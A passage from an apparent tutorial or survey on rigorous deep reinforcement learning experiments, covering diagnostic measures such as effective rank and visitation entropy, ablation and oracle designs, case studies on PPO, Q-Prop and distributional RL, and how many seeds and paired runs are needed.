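| Game | Score advantage of high-rank agents, ReLU | Score advantage of high-rank agents, tanh |
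|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.089 ± 0.025 | 0.009 ± 0.005 |
| Gravitar | 1.146 ± 0.163 | 0.185 ± 0.118 |

They call these differences treatment effects, but nobody randomly assigned ranks to the agents. The learning rate alone could produce such a difference, because it affects both rank and score. Lowering the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 reduced the rank by about 54.

A low rank also means different things at different points in training. In Gulcehre and colleagues' long runs, rank dropped within a few updates of the start, rose as the agent learned useful behaviour, and in some settings collapsed again as performance fell. Agents with low learning rates often had low rank because they had barely begun to learn, while those with high rates had often reached the later collapse in rank and performance.

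The measure also depends on the scale of the features. In the example above, suppose each singular value is the size of one feature. Multiplying the two smallest features by 100 gives singular values of 10, 10, 5, 5 and 1 and raises the effective rank from 3 to 5. The network can represent the same values as before, because the output layer can divide the corresponding weights by 100. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) similarly points out that a method could keep full rank just by inflating irrelevant features.

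The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both found that rank and performance fell together in ReLU networks trained for a long time on fixed data. Gulcehre and colleagues showed that this pattern does not hold for agents in general. A low rank is therefore a reason to investigate a particular agent, but comparing the ranks of two different architectures gives little evidence of which is better.

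### Inactive units and the ability to keep learning

A ReLU unit is *dead* if it outputs zero for every input. The usual training updates cannot revive it while its inputs stay the same. If 450 of a layer's 512 units are dead, the layer's effective rank cannot exceed 62. Gulcehre and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches produced more dead units, and that the number of dead units closely tracked the final collapse in rank. Few units were dead at the start of training, so the collapse at that point had some other cause.

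In practice, researchers can only check a sample of inputs. A unit that responds only to the last room of a game will look dead if the agent has not reached that room, and the count of dead units may fall once the agent gets there. Researchers also cannot use the count to compare ReLU with tanh, because a tanh unit can become almost useless by getting stuck near 1 or −1 without outputting zero.

Researchers often use dead units and low rank as signs of *loss of plasticity*, a decline in the network's ability to learn from new data. A more direct test is to save the network at several points in training, give each copy the same new targets to learn, and compare its progress with that of a fresh network. The result depends on the targets, since a network may be slow to learn random numbers but quick to learn a slight change in the game.

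*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where an agent stopped improving well below the best possible score, but lost plasticity, an obvious explanation, was not the cause. PPO is a widely used algorithm that collects a batch of experience from many copies of an environment, updates its policy several times on that batch, and then collects a new one. It limits how far the policy can move from an earlier version of itself. Beukman and colleagues suspected that the policy was changing too much between batches, given how noisy each batch was, so it kept jumping around a good policy without settling on it.

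Unlike lost plasticity, this explanation predicts that restricting how far the policy moves should let a stuck agent improve at once, with the same network. Beukman and colleagues tested this on a task with 512 simulated robot bodies, using five runs per condition. They took agents that had stopped improving and tied their policies more closely to older versions. The agents immediately resumed learning and eventually did as well as agents trained with the tighter limit from the start. Loosening the limit on good agents made them drop to the lower plateau. Gradients and policy changes also stayed large during the plateau, so large updates alone are not a sign of healthy learning.

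Collecting more data per batch should also help, because it reduces the noise. Beukman and colleagues therefore trained PPO on Kinetix, a large family of physics puzzles, with over a million parallel environments, 512 times as many as an earlier study used. The earlier setup stopped improving before ten billion steps and then got worse, while the new one kept improving up to a trillion steps.

The Kinetix result is weaker evidence about the cause, because adding environments reduced noise and tied the policy to older versions but also gave the agent more varied puzzles in each batch. Beukman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by McLean and colleagues in which training on more tasks reduced loss of plasticity, so plasticity might have contributed to the Kinetix result. Beukman and colleagues also limited their analysis to tasks with frequent rewards. Other agents may still plateau because they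 have lost plasticity, but a plateau alone is poor evidence of that.

### Visitation entropy in large environments

An agent may also stop improving because it keeps visiting the same states. In a small maze, a researcher can detect this by counting visits and computing the visitation entropy. Policy entropy is easier to compute in a large environment, but it is a poor substitute.

An agent starts at the left end of a corridor of 1,000 squares and takes 1,000 steps, moving left or right with equal probability. Its policy entropy is ln 2, the highest possible with two actions. But its moves mostly cancel out, and it finishes only about 25 squares from the start on average. Its visitation entropy is about 3.8 nats, the same as if it had spread its time evenly over 45 squares. An agent that always moves right has a policy entropy of zero but visits every square, which gives it a visitation entropy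 of 6.9 nats.

Something similar may happen with simulated robots. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) presents a method meant to make policies more random, but finds that the method did not consistently increase the entropy of visited states compared with SAC.

The simplest way to extend visitation entropy to continuous states is to divide each coordinate into bins and count visits to each cell. Twenty coordinates with ten bins each give 10²⁰ cells, so a million samples will mostly fall in different cells, and the entropy will be close to ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, for almost any agent. Binning also discards the distances between states in the same cell. *SUN* (2026) shows two distributions over the same nine cells that both have a binned entropy of ln 9, but whose entropies differ by more than 3 nats when measured from the distances between samples.

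The usual alternative is a *nearest-neighbour estimator*, which treats a region as sparsely visited if the samples in it are far apart:

Ĥ = ψ(n) − ψ(k) + ln c + (d/n) · Σᵢ ln ρₖ(i)

Here n is the number of samples, d is the number of coordinates, and ρₖ(i) is the distance from sample i to its k-th nearest neighbour. The constant c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. *SUN* uses k = 10. *K-Myriad* (2026) notes that the estimate approaches the true entropy as the number of samples grows. This guarantee is for independent samples, but an agent's consecutive states are usually close together.

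The result depends on how the researcher describes a state. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to it for every coordinate. Changing the units of only some coordinates is worse because it changes which samples count as neighbours, and so can change which agent ranks first. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* rescales each environment's observations with one mean and one standard deviation, computed over equal numbers of states from every method and run. If each method had its own scale, an agent that barely moved could appear to explore widely.

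With images, researchers usually measure distances between features that a network computes. *ELEMENT* (2024) describes one method that learns these features during training and another that uses a network with fixed random weights. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) argues for a fixed network because the distance between two states then stays the same throughout training. With learned features, entropy could rise because the network has spread the same states further apart. But a fixed network may place two importantly different states close together, such as a room with a key and the same room without it.

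The result also depends on the time window measured. An agent that spends the first half of training in one room and the second half in another of equal size has a lifetime entropy ln 2 higher than its entropy in either half. *SUN* measures all the experience the agent has stored, which shows how varied its data is. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* runs the current policy in 64 fresh environments, which shows how widely the agent explores now. An agent that explored early and then settled on one route would score well on the first measurement and badly on the second.

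### When noise counts as exploration

Even a perfect estimate of visitation entropy can reward pointless behaviour. If a television in one room shows random images, an agent can see endless new states by staying in front of it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains this *noisy-TV problem* as a confusion between uncertainty that more experience would reduce and randomness that it would not. The television may always be on, or one of the agent's actions may change the picture.

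*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tests this in a gridworld where one room contains such noise, which expands the environment to 371 states. PPO with the RND bonus visited 91% of the states, while a goal-seeking method called SGCRL visited 36%. Coverage alone is a misleading way to compare their exploration, because PPO spent two to four times as long as SGCRL in the noisy room, and adding the noise reduced its success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for SGCRL.

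A three-state example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that the problem is in the goal itself, not in the estimate. The agent does not know which of two possible worlds it is in. From the start state, the action TEST leads to state 0 in one world and state 1 in the other, so the agent can identify its world by trying TEST once. The action RANDOM leads to either state with equal probability in both worlds, so its outcome gives no information about which world the agent is in. After either action, the agent stays in the state it reaches. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the visitation entropy is 0.33 nats for TEST and 0.95 nats for RANDOM. An agent that maximises visitation entropy therefore chooses RANDOM and does not learn which world it is in.

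To check for this, an experimenter can add noise that has no effect on the task. *CIG* (2026) does so in several environments. In one, the floor changes colour at random whenever the agent uses its "drop" action, and in another the agent can change the colour of a maze's walls without moving. Computing the entropy from the full image and again from position alone would show whether an exploration method was producing new colours or reaching new places. However, position alone leaves out information that can matter, such as whether the agent has picked up a key.

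### Where the agent can go from here

Visitation entropy is computed over all of an agent's experience, so it can be high even when the agent can reach few states from any one state. Suppose that half of all episodes start in one closed room of 50 squares and half in another of the same size, and that the agent divides its time evenly among the squares in each room. The overall entropy is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but the agent can reach only 50 squares from any given square, and the entropy over those is ln 50, or 3.9 nats.

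A *future visitation measure* captures this difference. For each state and action, it gives the distribution of the states and actions that follow, usually with more weight on the near future. *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures* (2024) uses this distribution to define an extra reward for exploration. *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, Reinforcement Learning Journal, 2026) covers the same idea.

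The distribution is recursive because what follows the current step is the next state and action, plus whatever follows those. An agent can therefore learn it by bootstrapping from data that another policy collected. However, the researcher then measures the entropy of a learned model, which may be wrong about states the agent has rarely seen. Random noise would also raise this entropy.

### Testing the measure itself

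A researcher can first test a measure on a case where the right answer is known. For the nearest-neighbour estimator, one can draw samples from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, whose entropy is about 1.42d nats. If the estimator is off by 5 nats with the experiment's own d and n, a difference of 2 nats between agents may be due to estimation error. Kumar and colleagues' gridworld served the same purpose for effective rank, since it let them compare the rank with the network's ability to represent the optimal values. Such a check can only show that a measure works in the cases tested, and theirs did not reveal the problem with tanh.

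The next step is to change the rank and see whether performance changes too. No single intervention changes only the rank, so it helps to try several that raise it in different ways. If rank itself matters, they should have similar effects on the score. Kumar and colleagues' penalty raised both rank and score in offline DQN. In Gulcehre and colleagues' experiments, switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank by about 67, but agents with higher rank did not reliably perform better. Adding a strong second training objective, which rewards the network for giving similar features to altered copies of the same image, prevented the collapse in rank but made the agents worse. The penalty therefore probably helped through a more specific effect than raising the rank.

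A measure should also predict the results of runs that played no part in choosing it. Gulcehre and colleagues tried using effective rank and the number of dead units to pick the best of 12 learning rates without looking at the scores. They report the *regret*, which is how far the chosen agent falls short of the best one, so lower is better. (One sentence in their paper reverses this scale, but their conclusions fit only this reading.)

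| Training steps | Regret, choosing by highest rank | Regret, choosing by fewest dead units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.24 ± 0.12 | 0.45 ± 0.11 |
| 20 million | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.12 |

Rank did better in the short runs, and dead units did better in the long ones. The standard errors are so large that both differences, and therefore the apparent reversal, could be due to chance. Still, a researcher who had seen only the long runs might have relied on dead units and then chosen badly in short runs. It is safer to choose the measure and its threshold using one set of games, networks and training lengths, then test them on others, including at least one network with a different activation function.

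## Isolating the cause of an improvement

An intervention can improve an agent for a reason the researcher did not have in mind, as Kumar and colleagues' penalty probably did. Four kinds of intervention, listed roughly from weakest to strongest, help narrow down the reason.

| Intervention | What a change in performance shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the component (an *ablation*) | This version of the method needs the component | Which property of the component matters |
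| Replace it with one that lacks the proposed mechanism (a *negative control*) | The mechanism matters, apart from the component's side effects | Whether the replacement differs in some other way |
| Supply the mechanism by other means | The mechanism can produce the improvement without the component | Whether the component works that way too |
| Replace a learned part with an exact one (an *oracle*) | Errors in the learned part limit performance, and by roughly how much | Whether any practical method could remove those errors |

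For an exploration bonus in a maze, the ablation sets the bonus's weight, β, to zero. The negative control gives the agent bonuses recorded from another agent (random rewards play a similar role in experiments on language models). The experimenter could also drop the bonus and improve exploration another way, by starting episodes in rarely visited squares. An oracle would give the learner equal amounts of data for every action in every square. If even that did not raise the return, poor exploration was not limiting it.

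### Why removal alone misleads

A common kind of ablation study removes one component at a time from the finished method and reports each drop in score as that component's contribution. Suppose a baseline agent scores 100, adding either A or B alone raises the score to 110, and adding both raises it to 160. Removing either component from the full agent lowers the score by 50, so the reported contributions sum to 100, although the total gain is only 60.

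Adding the components one at a time gives the opposite error, because each seems to be worth 10 points, for a total of 20. The difference comes from the interaction between the components, which is 160 − 110 − 110 + 100 = 40 points. Removal counts those 40 points twice, while addition leaves them out. Splitting the 40 points evenly would credit each component with 30 and give the correct total, but no change to the agent would raise or lower its score by 30.

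Removing one component at a time can also hide a component that matters. If A alone, B alone and both together all score 160, removing either one leaves the score unchanged. A researcher who then dropped both as useless would see the score fall back to 100. A factorial design avoids both mistakes because it includes the agent with neither component and the agents with only one.

A learning rate that suits the full agent may be too high once a component is removed, so some of the drop in performance may come from the learning rate. The experimenter should retune each version with the same effort.

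### Gradient variance and action-dependent baselines

A *policy gradient* method adjusts a policy directly by raising the probability of actions that turned out well. It estimates the direction of improvement from a limited sample of experience, and noise in the estimate slows learning.

Suppose one parameter controls an agent's choice between two actions, which it picks with equal probability and which return 101 and 99. The method multiplies the return by +0.5 after the first action and by −0.5 after the second, so its estimate is either 50.5 or −49.5. The average, 0.5, correctly favours the first action, but any single estimate is mostly noise. Subtracting a *baseline* of 100 from the return removes this noise, because the estimate is then 0.5 whichever action the agent takes.

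An ordinary baseline depends only on the state. Several papers from 2017 and 2018 made it depend on the action as well and reported faster learning, which they explained by lower variance. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the variance itself. They split it into three parts:

total variance = Σ_s + Σ_a + Σ_τ

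Σ_s is the variance from visiting a limited number of states, Σ_a is the variance from trying only one action in each, and Σ_τ is the variance from the chance events that follow. A baseline affects only Σ_a, and a perfect action-dependent baseline would reduce it to zero. The Σ_a that remains under an ordinary baseline is therefore the most variance that an action-dependent baseline could remove. If Σ_s, Σ_a and Σ_τ were 5, 15 and 80 under an ordinary baseline, a perfect action-dependent baseline would cut the total variance by only 15%.

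Tucker and colleagues measured these parts while training simulated robots with TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. With plain discounted returns on the Humanoid robot, Σ_τ was so much larger than Σ_a that even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have made little difference. They then reduced Σ_τ with a standard technique that replaces part of the return with value estimates. A perfect action-dependent baseline would now have helped, but the learned baselines had much higher variance than the perfect one, and making them depend on the action made little difference.

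This left the reported gains unexplained, so Tucker and colleagues read the published code. One of the methods, Q-Prop, adds a correction to its estimate because an action-dependent baseline would otherwise shift the estimate's average. The code divided the main part of the estimate by its standard deviation but did not divide the correction. With a standard deviation of 10, the correction would get ten times its proper weight, and the estimate would be wrong on average.

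They divided the correction by the same number and compared the repaired Q-Prop with the original code and TRPO over ten seeds. On two simulated robots, the original code beat the other two, which did about equally well. On a simple pole-balancing task, all three were almost the same. The original code's gain on the robots had come from a bias that Q-Prop was supposed to avoid.

Another paper had reported that making the baseline depend on the action reduced variance by as much as six orders of magnitude. As a negative control, Tucker and colleagues added an ordinary state-dependent baseline to that paper's code and got a comparable reduction. The code trained its value function poorly, so almost any baseline would have helped.

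If poor value estimates add more noise than the lack of an action-dependent baseline, improving the estimates should help more than adding such a baseline. Tucker and colleagues tested this by giving the value function the time left in the episode, since an agent with few steps left can't collect much more reward. Over five seeds per environment, TRPO with this change outperformed TRPO with either type of baseline. They expect action-dependent baselines to be more useful where a single action, such as a step off a cliff, can decide the outcome, but did not test such a task.

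### How much of PPO's advantage was in the code?

PPO succeeded TRPO and limits policy changes more simply. It computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and *clips* it, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action had a probability of 0.5, raising it above 0.6 doesn't improve PPO's objective any further. Many researchers attributed PPO's higher scores to clipping.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identified nine changes in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling rewards, normalising observations, and gradually lowering the learning rate. Almost all of them would also work with TRPO, so Engstrom and colleagues built a PPO without the changes and a TRPO with them. They averaged each score over at least 80 trained agents.

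| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with code changes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO, with code changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO, without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between the first and last rows, which differ by 501 points on Walker2d. Adding the code changes to TRPO gains 259 points, and then switching to PPO's update gains another 242. Switching the update first loses 56 points, and then adding the code changes gains 557. The code changes therefore account for 52% or 111% of the gap, depending on the order. The figures are 90% or 79% on Hopper and 202% or 60% on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues' main conclusion, that the code changes produced most of PPO's advantage, holds in either order on all three robots, though only barely on Walker2d when the code changes come first.

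Engstrom and colleagues also write that the choice between PPO and TRPO has no significant effect when both have the code changes or both lack them, but their Humanoid results contradict this. With the code changes, TRPO's 95% interval is 979 to 1,083, far above PPO's 785 to 827. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because the team searched for the best set of code changes for TRPO but gave PPO a fixed set from a public code library.

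They also removed clipping from PPO while keeping code changes of the same kind, again after searching for the best set. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes PPO without clipping as indistinguishable from the full algorithm. That description is fair for Humanoid and arguable for Hopper, but on Walker2d the version without clipping scored 425 points lower than full PPO, despite the extra tuning.

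Clipping limits changes to the policy less than its name suggests. All the ratios start at 1 for each batch, so clipping cannot affect the first update. When a later update moves a ratio out of range, clipping removes the gradient that would push it further but does not pull it back. The optimiser's settings therefore strongly influence how far the policy moves. Engstrom and colleagues found that the supposedly minor code changes also affected this distance, which clipping is meant to control. On Humanoid, it tended to grow throughout training without the changes, while in standard PPO, which includes them, it peaked about halfway and then fell.

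Later work has extended the finding. According to the same survey, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) trained 250,000 agents and traced most of the variation in their results to how they normalised observations, set the initial weights and lowered the learning rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches that the implementation is part of the algorithm.

### Why learning a distribution of returns helps

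*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) investigates why C51 scored well by comparing pairs of learners that receive identical experience. One learner in each pair learns only the average return for each action, and the other learns the distribution of returns, as C51 does.

Suppose the first learner's estimate is 5, and the second assigns equal probability to returns of 0 and 10. Both are updated a tenth of the way toward a target of 8. The first estimate becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3. The second learner now assigns 45% probability to 0, 45% to 10 and 10% to 8, which also averages 5.3. Since both learners choose actions by their averages, they behave identically.

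Lyle and colleagues proved that the average of a learned distribution stays equal to the average an ordinary learner estimates, for many learners that use tables and some that use weighted sums of fixed features. In those settings, learning a distribution cannot reduce the noise in the average or help the agent find the best action. They confirmed this in a 12-by-12 gridworld, where the two kinds of learner performed identically when started from the same seed. On two control tasks with fixed features, the distributional learners did no better than DQN's method and often did worse. According to the theory, one of them should have matched it, and Lyle and colleagues attribute the difference to starting weights that broke an assumption of the proof.

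When Lyle and colleagues used a small neural network instead, C51 generally outperformed DQN. But another distributional learner, which fitted its distribution differently, did worse than C51 and failed badly on the harder task. Learning a distribution was therefore not enough to produce C51's improvement, even with a network. They suspected that part of C51's advantage came from how it represents the distribution. They did not test whether learning a distribution gives the network richer features.

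C51 also differs from DQN in its loss function. It divides the possible returns into bins and trains the network to assign the right probability to each bin, as in image classification. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of loss without learning how returns vary. If the bins are at whole numbers and the usual target is 7.3, one of its methods assigns 70% to bin 7 and 30% to bin 8, a label that contains the same information as the number 7.3.

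A smoother version, which spreads each label over about six bins, beat squared error by 30% on Atari games with a large network and by 67% on robotic manipulation. The classification loss can therefore raise scores without a model of the return distribution. Some or all of C51's original gain may have come from its loss rather than from modeling the distribution, but the experiments do not show how much.

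In *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026) studied a newer type of value network, which starts from a random number and refines it into an estimate over several steps. Many of its developers had attributed its success to its ability to represent distributions of returns. To test this explanation, Agrawalla and colleagues trained the same network, with the same hyperparameters, on either the average return or the full distribution. Training on the average succeeded more often on two robot tasks (52% against 30%, and 86% against 74%) and equally often on two others.

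They also checked that the change had worked as intended. On the first task, the variance of the network's estimates was 4.5 when it learned the distribution and 0.2 when it learned the average. So the distributional version was learning something about how returns vary, but this did not improve its performance. The shared hyperparameters may have suited the average version better, and the comparison covered only four tasks. Still, the result is good evidence that modelling the distribution is not what makes this network successful.

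### Oracles and bottlenecks

An ablation can't show what limits a method's performance, because the limit may be a step that every version does badly. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) looked for such limits in eight environments small enough to solve exactly. It used *fitted Q-iteration*, a relative of DQN that repeatedly computes targets for the action values and then fits a network to them.

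"Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms" compares three versions of Q-learning. The first uses the environment's true rules to compute exact targets for every state and action, so its only errors come from the network and from bootstrapping. The second estimates the targets from samples. The third also draws those samples from a memory of past experience, as DQN does. An error that is absent from the first version but appears in a later one must come from the sampling or the memory.

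With exact targets, small networks still ended up far from the correct values. This could be partly because a small network cannot represent those values, so Fu and colleagues also fitted the networks directly to them. The small networks came considerably closer this way, so bootstrapping caused some of the error. This may be because a bootstrapped network must represent the intermediate values from every round as well as the final ones. The error was much smaller with large networks.

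Researchers had often blamed instability on moving targets. With exact targets, Fu and colleagues could slow the targets' movement without changing anything else. Doing so usually just delayed learning, and it helped slightly only with the two smallest networks. Estimates diverged in 0.9% of the experiments, far less often than van Hasselt and colleagues saw soft divergence on Atari, though the two studies used different environments and thresholds.

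Overfitting to the samples was a bigger problem. To find out how much a better stopping rule could help, Fu and colleagues trained the network fully in each round, then kept the intermediate version with the highest true return. No real agent could do this, so the modest improvement it produced is a rough upper limit on what better stopping could achieve. The limit is only rough because the best version in one round is not always the best start for the next.

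In large environments nobody knows the correct values, so researchers need a substitute for the oracle. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) studied offline methods that first learn a value function and then use it to train a policy. As a substitute, they varied the amount of data for each stage separately. If more data for the value function raises the score and more data for the policy does not, the value function is the bottleneck. They ran this test 15,488 times in eight environments.

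The way a method turned values into a policy often mattered more than how it learned the values. AWR, a common technique, imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high values. DDPG+BC instead adjusts the policy toward the action with the highest estimated value, with a penalty for straying from the data. With the same value-learning method on a walking robot, AWR scored 99 and DDPG+BC scored 191. DDPG+BC performed about as well as AWR or better in 15 of 16 settings. AWR's weights grow exponentially with value, so a few high-value actions can dominate the training. For example, an action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e².

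Park and colleagues also let trained agents keep learning from new experience on six tasks and compared their actions with those of expert policies. In many cases the agents' actions became closer to the expert's in the states they visited themselves but not in the states from the original data. Before this extra training, the policies were already about as good as they would get on the original states but did poorly on unfamiliar ones.

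The main exception was a large maze with rare rewards and long routes, where value learning mattered more. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, showed that this exception was important. They chose harder robot tasks, collected up to a billion steps of data for each, used more flexible policies and removed test goals that might require generalising beyond the data. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks. Using networks up to 35 times larger did not fix this, nor did nine sets of changes to the design and hyperparameters.

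One hypothesis is that errors build up over long tasks because each value estimate relies on the next one. One experiment tested this in an environment like a combination lock, where an agent must make the right choice at every step or return to the start. Ordinary DQN bootstraps at every step, while a modified version adds up 64 real rewards before bootstrapping. In a lock with 4,096 steps, the ordinary version therefore chains together 4,096 estimates and the modified one only 64. If each estimate added an error of 0.01, the total errors would be about 41 and 0.64, respectively.

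Both versions have the same correct values to learn, so the difficulty of representing those values cannot explain the result. The ordinary version's performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Methods that shorten the chain also did much better on the robot tasks, even with the original network size. The 2024 conclusion therefore holds for shorter tasks, but value learning can be the main limit on long ones.

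Shortening the chain is an imperfect oracle, however, because it can change the problem. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a method that learns only from short segments may be unable to tell the best policy from a worse one, even with unlimited data. If such a method fails, the researcher can't conclude that long chains of estimates were harmless.

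### Exploration without a reward

SGCRL, the goal-seeking method from the noisy-room experiment, explores effectively without a reward or an exploration bonus. It represents each state as a list of numbers and learns to give similar lists to states that tend to follow one another. The agent then heads for states whose lists resemble the goal's. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* proposes that almost every state's list resembles the goal's at first, and that a state loses this resemblance when the agent visits it without reaching the goal. The agent would then favor states it hasn't visited.

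The first experiment replaced the neural network with a table that stored the list for each state. The agent still explored well in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, so the behaviour does not require a network. This version had the rules of the puzzle in advance, which made its task easier.

They then replaced the lists with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, trained for the same objective. With three disks, the puzzle has 27 positions and therefore 729 scores, and changing one does not affect the others. The agent needed about 100 times as much experience with these scores. This suggests that the lists matter because they let the agent apply what it learns about one state to others.

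In the most direct test, the researchers changed how closely parts of a four-room maze resembled the goal. When they gave a patch of one room the same list as the goal, the agent visited that room much more often, and often detoured to the patch even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's list, the agent avoided it and found other routes, and no one could have predicted either result from a benchmark score.

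These interventions show that resemblance to the goal steers the agent, but not that the fall in resemblance after a visit drives exploration, because the researchers held the altered lists fixed. In a more relevant experiment, the agent pursued randomly chosen goals while it collected data. Frequently visited states kept their resemblance to the real goal, and the agent explored poorly. But random goals also send the agent to different places, so a cleaner test would keep the single goal and prevent visited states from losing their resemblance to it. If the fall in resemblance drives exploration, the agent should then keep returning to those states.

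### Do components interact too much to separate?

An experiment can measure the effect of adding a part to a particular agent, even when the agent's parts depend heavily on one another. In the example with A and B, adding A raises the score by 10 points without B and by 50 with it. Both figures are correct, but no single number describes A's contribution, which is a good reason not to divide a gain among the parts.

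A researcher can also draw firm conclusions without reducing a cause's contribution to a single number. The interactions in Engstrom and colleagues' data are large. The code changes raised PPO's score by 298 points more than TRPO's on Walker2d, and by 312 points less on Humanoid. They still accounted for more than half of PPO's advantage in every case, which is enough to reject the view that clipping produced most of it.

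Some experimental designs reduce the interactions between components. Park and colleagues (2024) used only methods in which policy training cannot affect the value function, so they could train several policies from the same values. Their findings may therefore not apply to methods that train both together. Measuring an internal quantity can also help. For example, the three parts of the gradient variance sum exactly to the total, although their effects on the return may not be additive.

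Testing every combination of components is hardest when there are many of them. Nine code changes make 512 combinations, and Engstrom and colleagues had enough compute to test every combination of only four of the changes. It takes fewer runs to add or remove all nine as a group, then split the group if it makes a difference. If the group has no overall effect, a few of the changes are still worth testing separately, because a helpful one may be cancelling out a harmful one.

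## How many runs, how much tuning, and how to judge the result

Engstrom and colleagues averaged results over at least 80 agents per condition to compare PPO with TRPO, while Beukman and colleagues used five to show that stuck agents could resume learning. Both choices are defensible, because variation between runs can easily hide a gain of a few per cent in return, whereas an agent that starts learning again is easy to tell from one that stays stuck.

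### Runs and the size of the effect

Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation between runs, σ, and their true averages differ by d standard deviations. With n runs of each, the measured difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To count as significant at the 5% level, it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of experiments (a *power* of 80%), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting dσ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) gives

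n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d²

| d | Chance that a run of the better method beats a run of the other | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 63 |
| 0.2 | 56% | About 390 |

An experiment with five runs per method can reliably detect only a difference of about two standard deviations or larger. Jordan and colleagues found that ranking many similar algorithms takes far more runs.

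The researcher can estimate σ from pilot runs, but should choose d based on the claim. In the maze experiment, a rise in visitation entropy of less than 0.3 nats would count against the claim about bonuses. If entropy has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats between runs, d is 1 and 16 runs per condition are enough. If the standard deviation is 0.6 nats, d is 0.5 and the experiment needs 63 runs per condition.

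A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. With 16 runs per condition and a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval extends about 0.22 nats on either side of the measured difference. A measured rise of 0.05 gives an interval from −0.17 to 0.27, which excludes 0.3 and so counts against the claim. A measured rise of 0.2 gives an interval from −0.02 to 0.42, which is inconclusive because it includes both 0 and 0.3.

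The formula assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, and they often don't. Patterson and colleagues found that about one DQN run in 20 did very badly on Puddle World, a small navigation task. Ten runs therefore have a 60% chance of including no such failures, in which case a researcher will overestimate the average and underestimate the spread. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports a similar problem. On two of its tasks, the confidence interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because those three runs happened to have similar scores.

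One run is sometimes enough. A single agent that solves a maze proves that the algorithm can solve it, though not how often it will. One trained model may also be enough if the goal is to measure that model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) defends a single-seed result about how many tokens a large language model accepts at a time from a faster draft model, because measurements on many prompts show how uncertain the average is. But it warns against using one seed to claim that one way of training is better than another. *Phantom Gains* (2026) illustrates the risk with three runs of a method that trains a language model on its own most common answers, all scored on the same 175 problems. The first run gained 20 problems and lost 11, which would have looked like an improvement on its own, but the second gained 19 and lost 29, and the third gained 18 and lost 24.

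### Pairing runs

Part of the spread between runs comes from luck that both methods could share, such as a difficult starting position. If each run of method A has a partner run of method B with the same starting conditions, the researcher can analyse the differences within pairs, and the shared luck cancels. When the scores in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed is about

16(1 − ρ)/d²

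For d = 0.5, this is 63 pairs if ρ is 0, about 31 if ρ is 0.5 and about 6 if ρ is 0.9. (With so few pairs, it is wise to add two or three, because the experimenter also has to estimate the spread.)

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses this design. It trains every variant on the same 50 seeds and compares two variants by averaging the 50 per-seed differences.

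Pairing runs does not make up for having very few of them. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends a test that randomly flips the sign of each paired difference and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Three pairs allow only eight patterns of signs, so even if method A wins all three, the two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. Five wins out of five give 0.06, and six out of six are needed to get below 0.05. The paper's experiments used small image and text classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for any learner.

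Giving two agents the same seed may also fail to pair them. Patterson and colleagues describe an experiment in which one agent has an extra network output that predicts the next state. Initializing the larger network uses more random numbers, so if the agent and the environment share one random-number generator, the two agents start their first episode in different places even though both runs have seed 0. Using separate generators for the agent and the environment fixes this.

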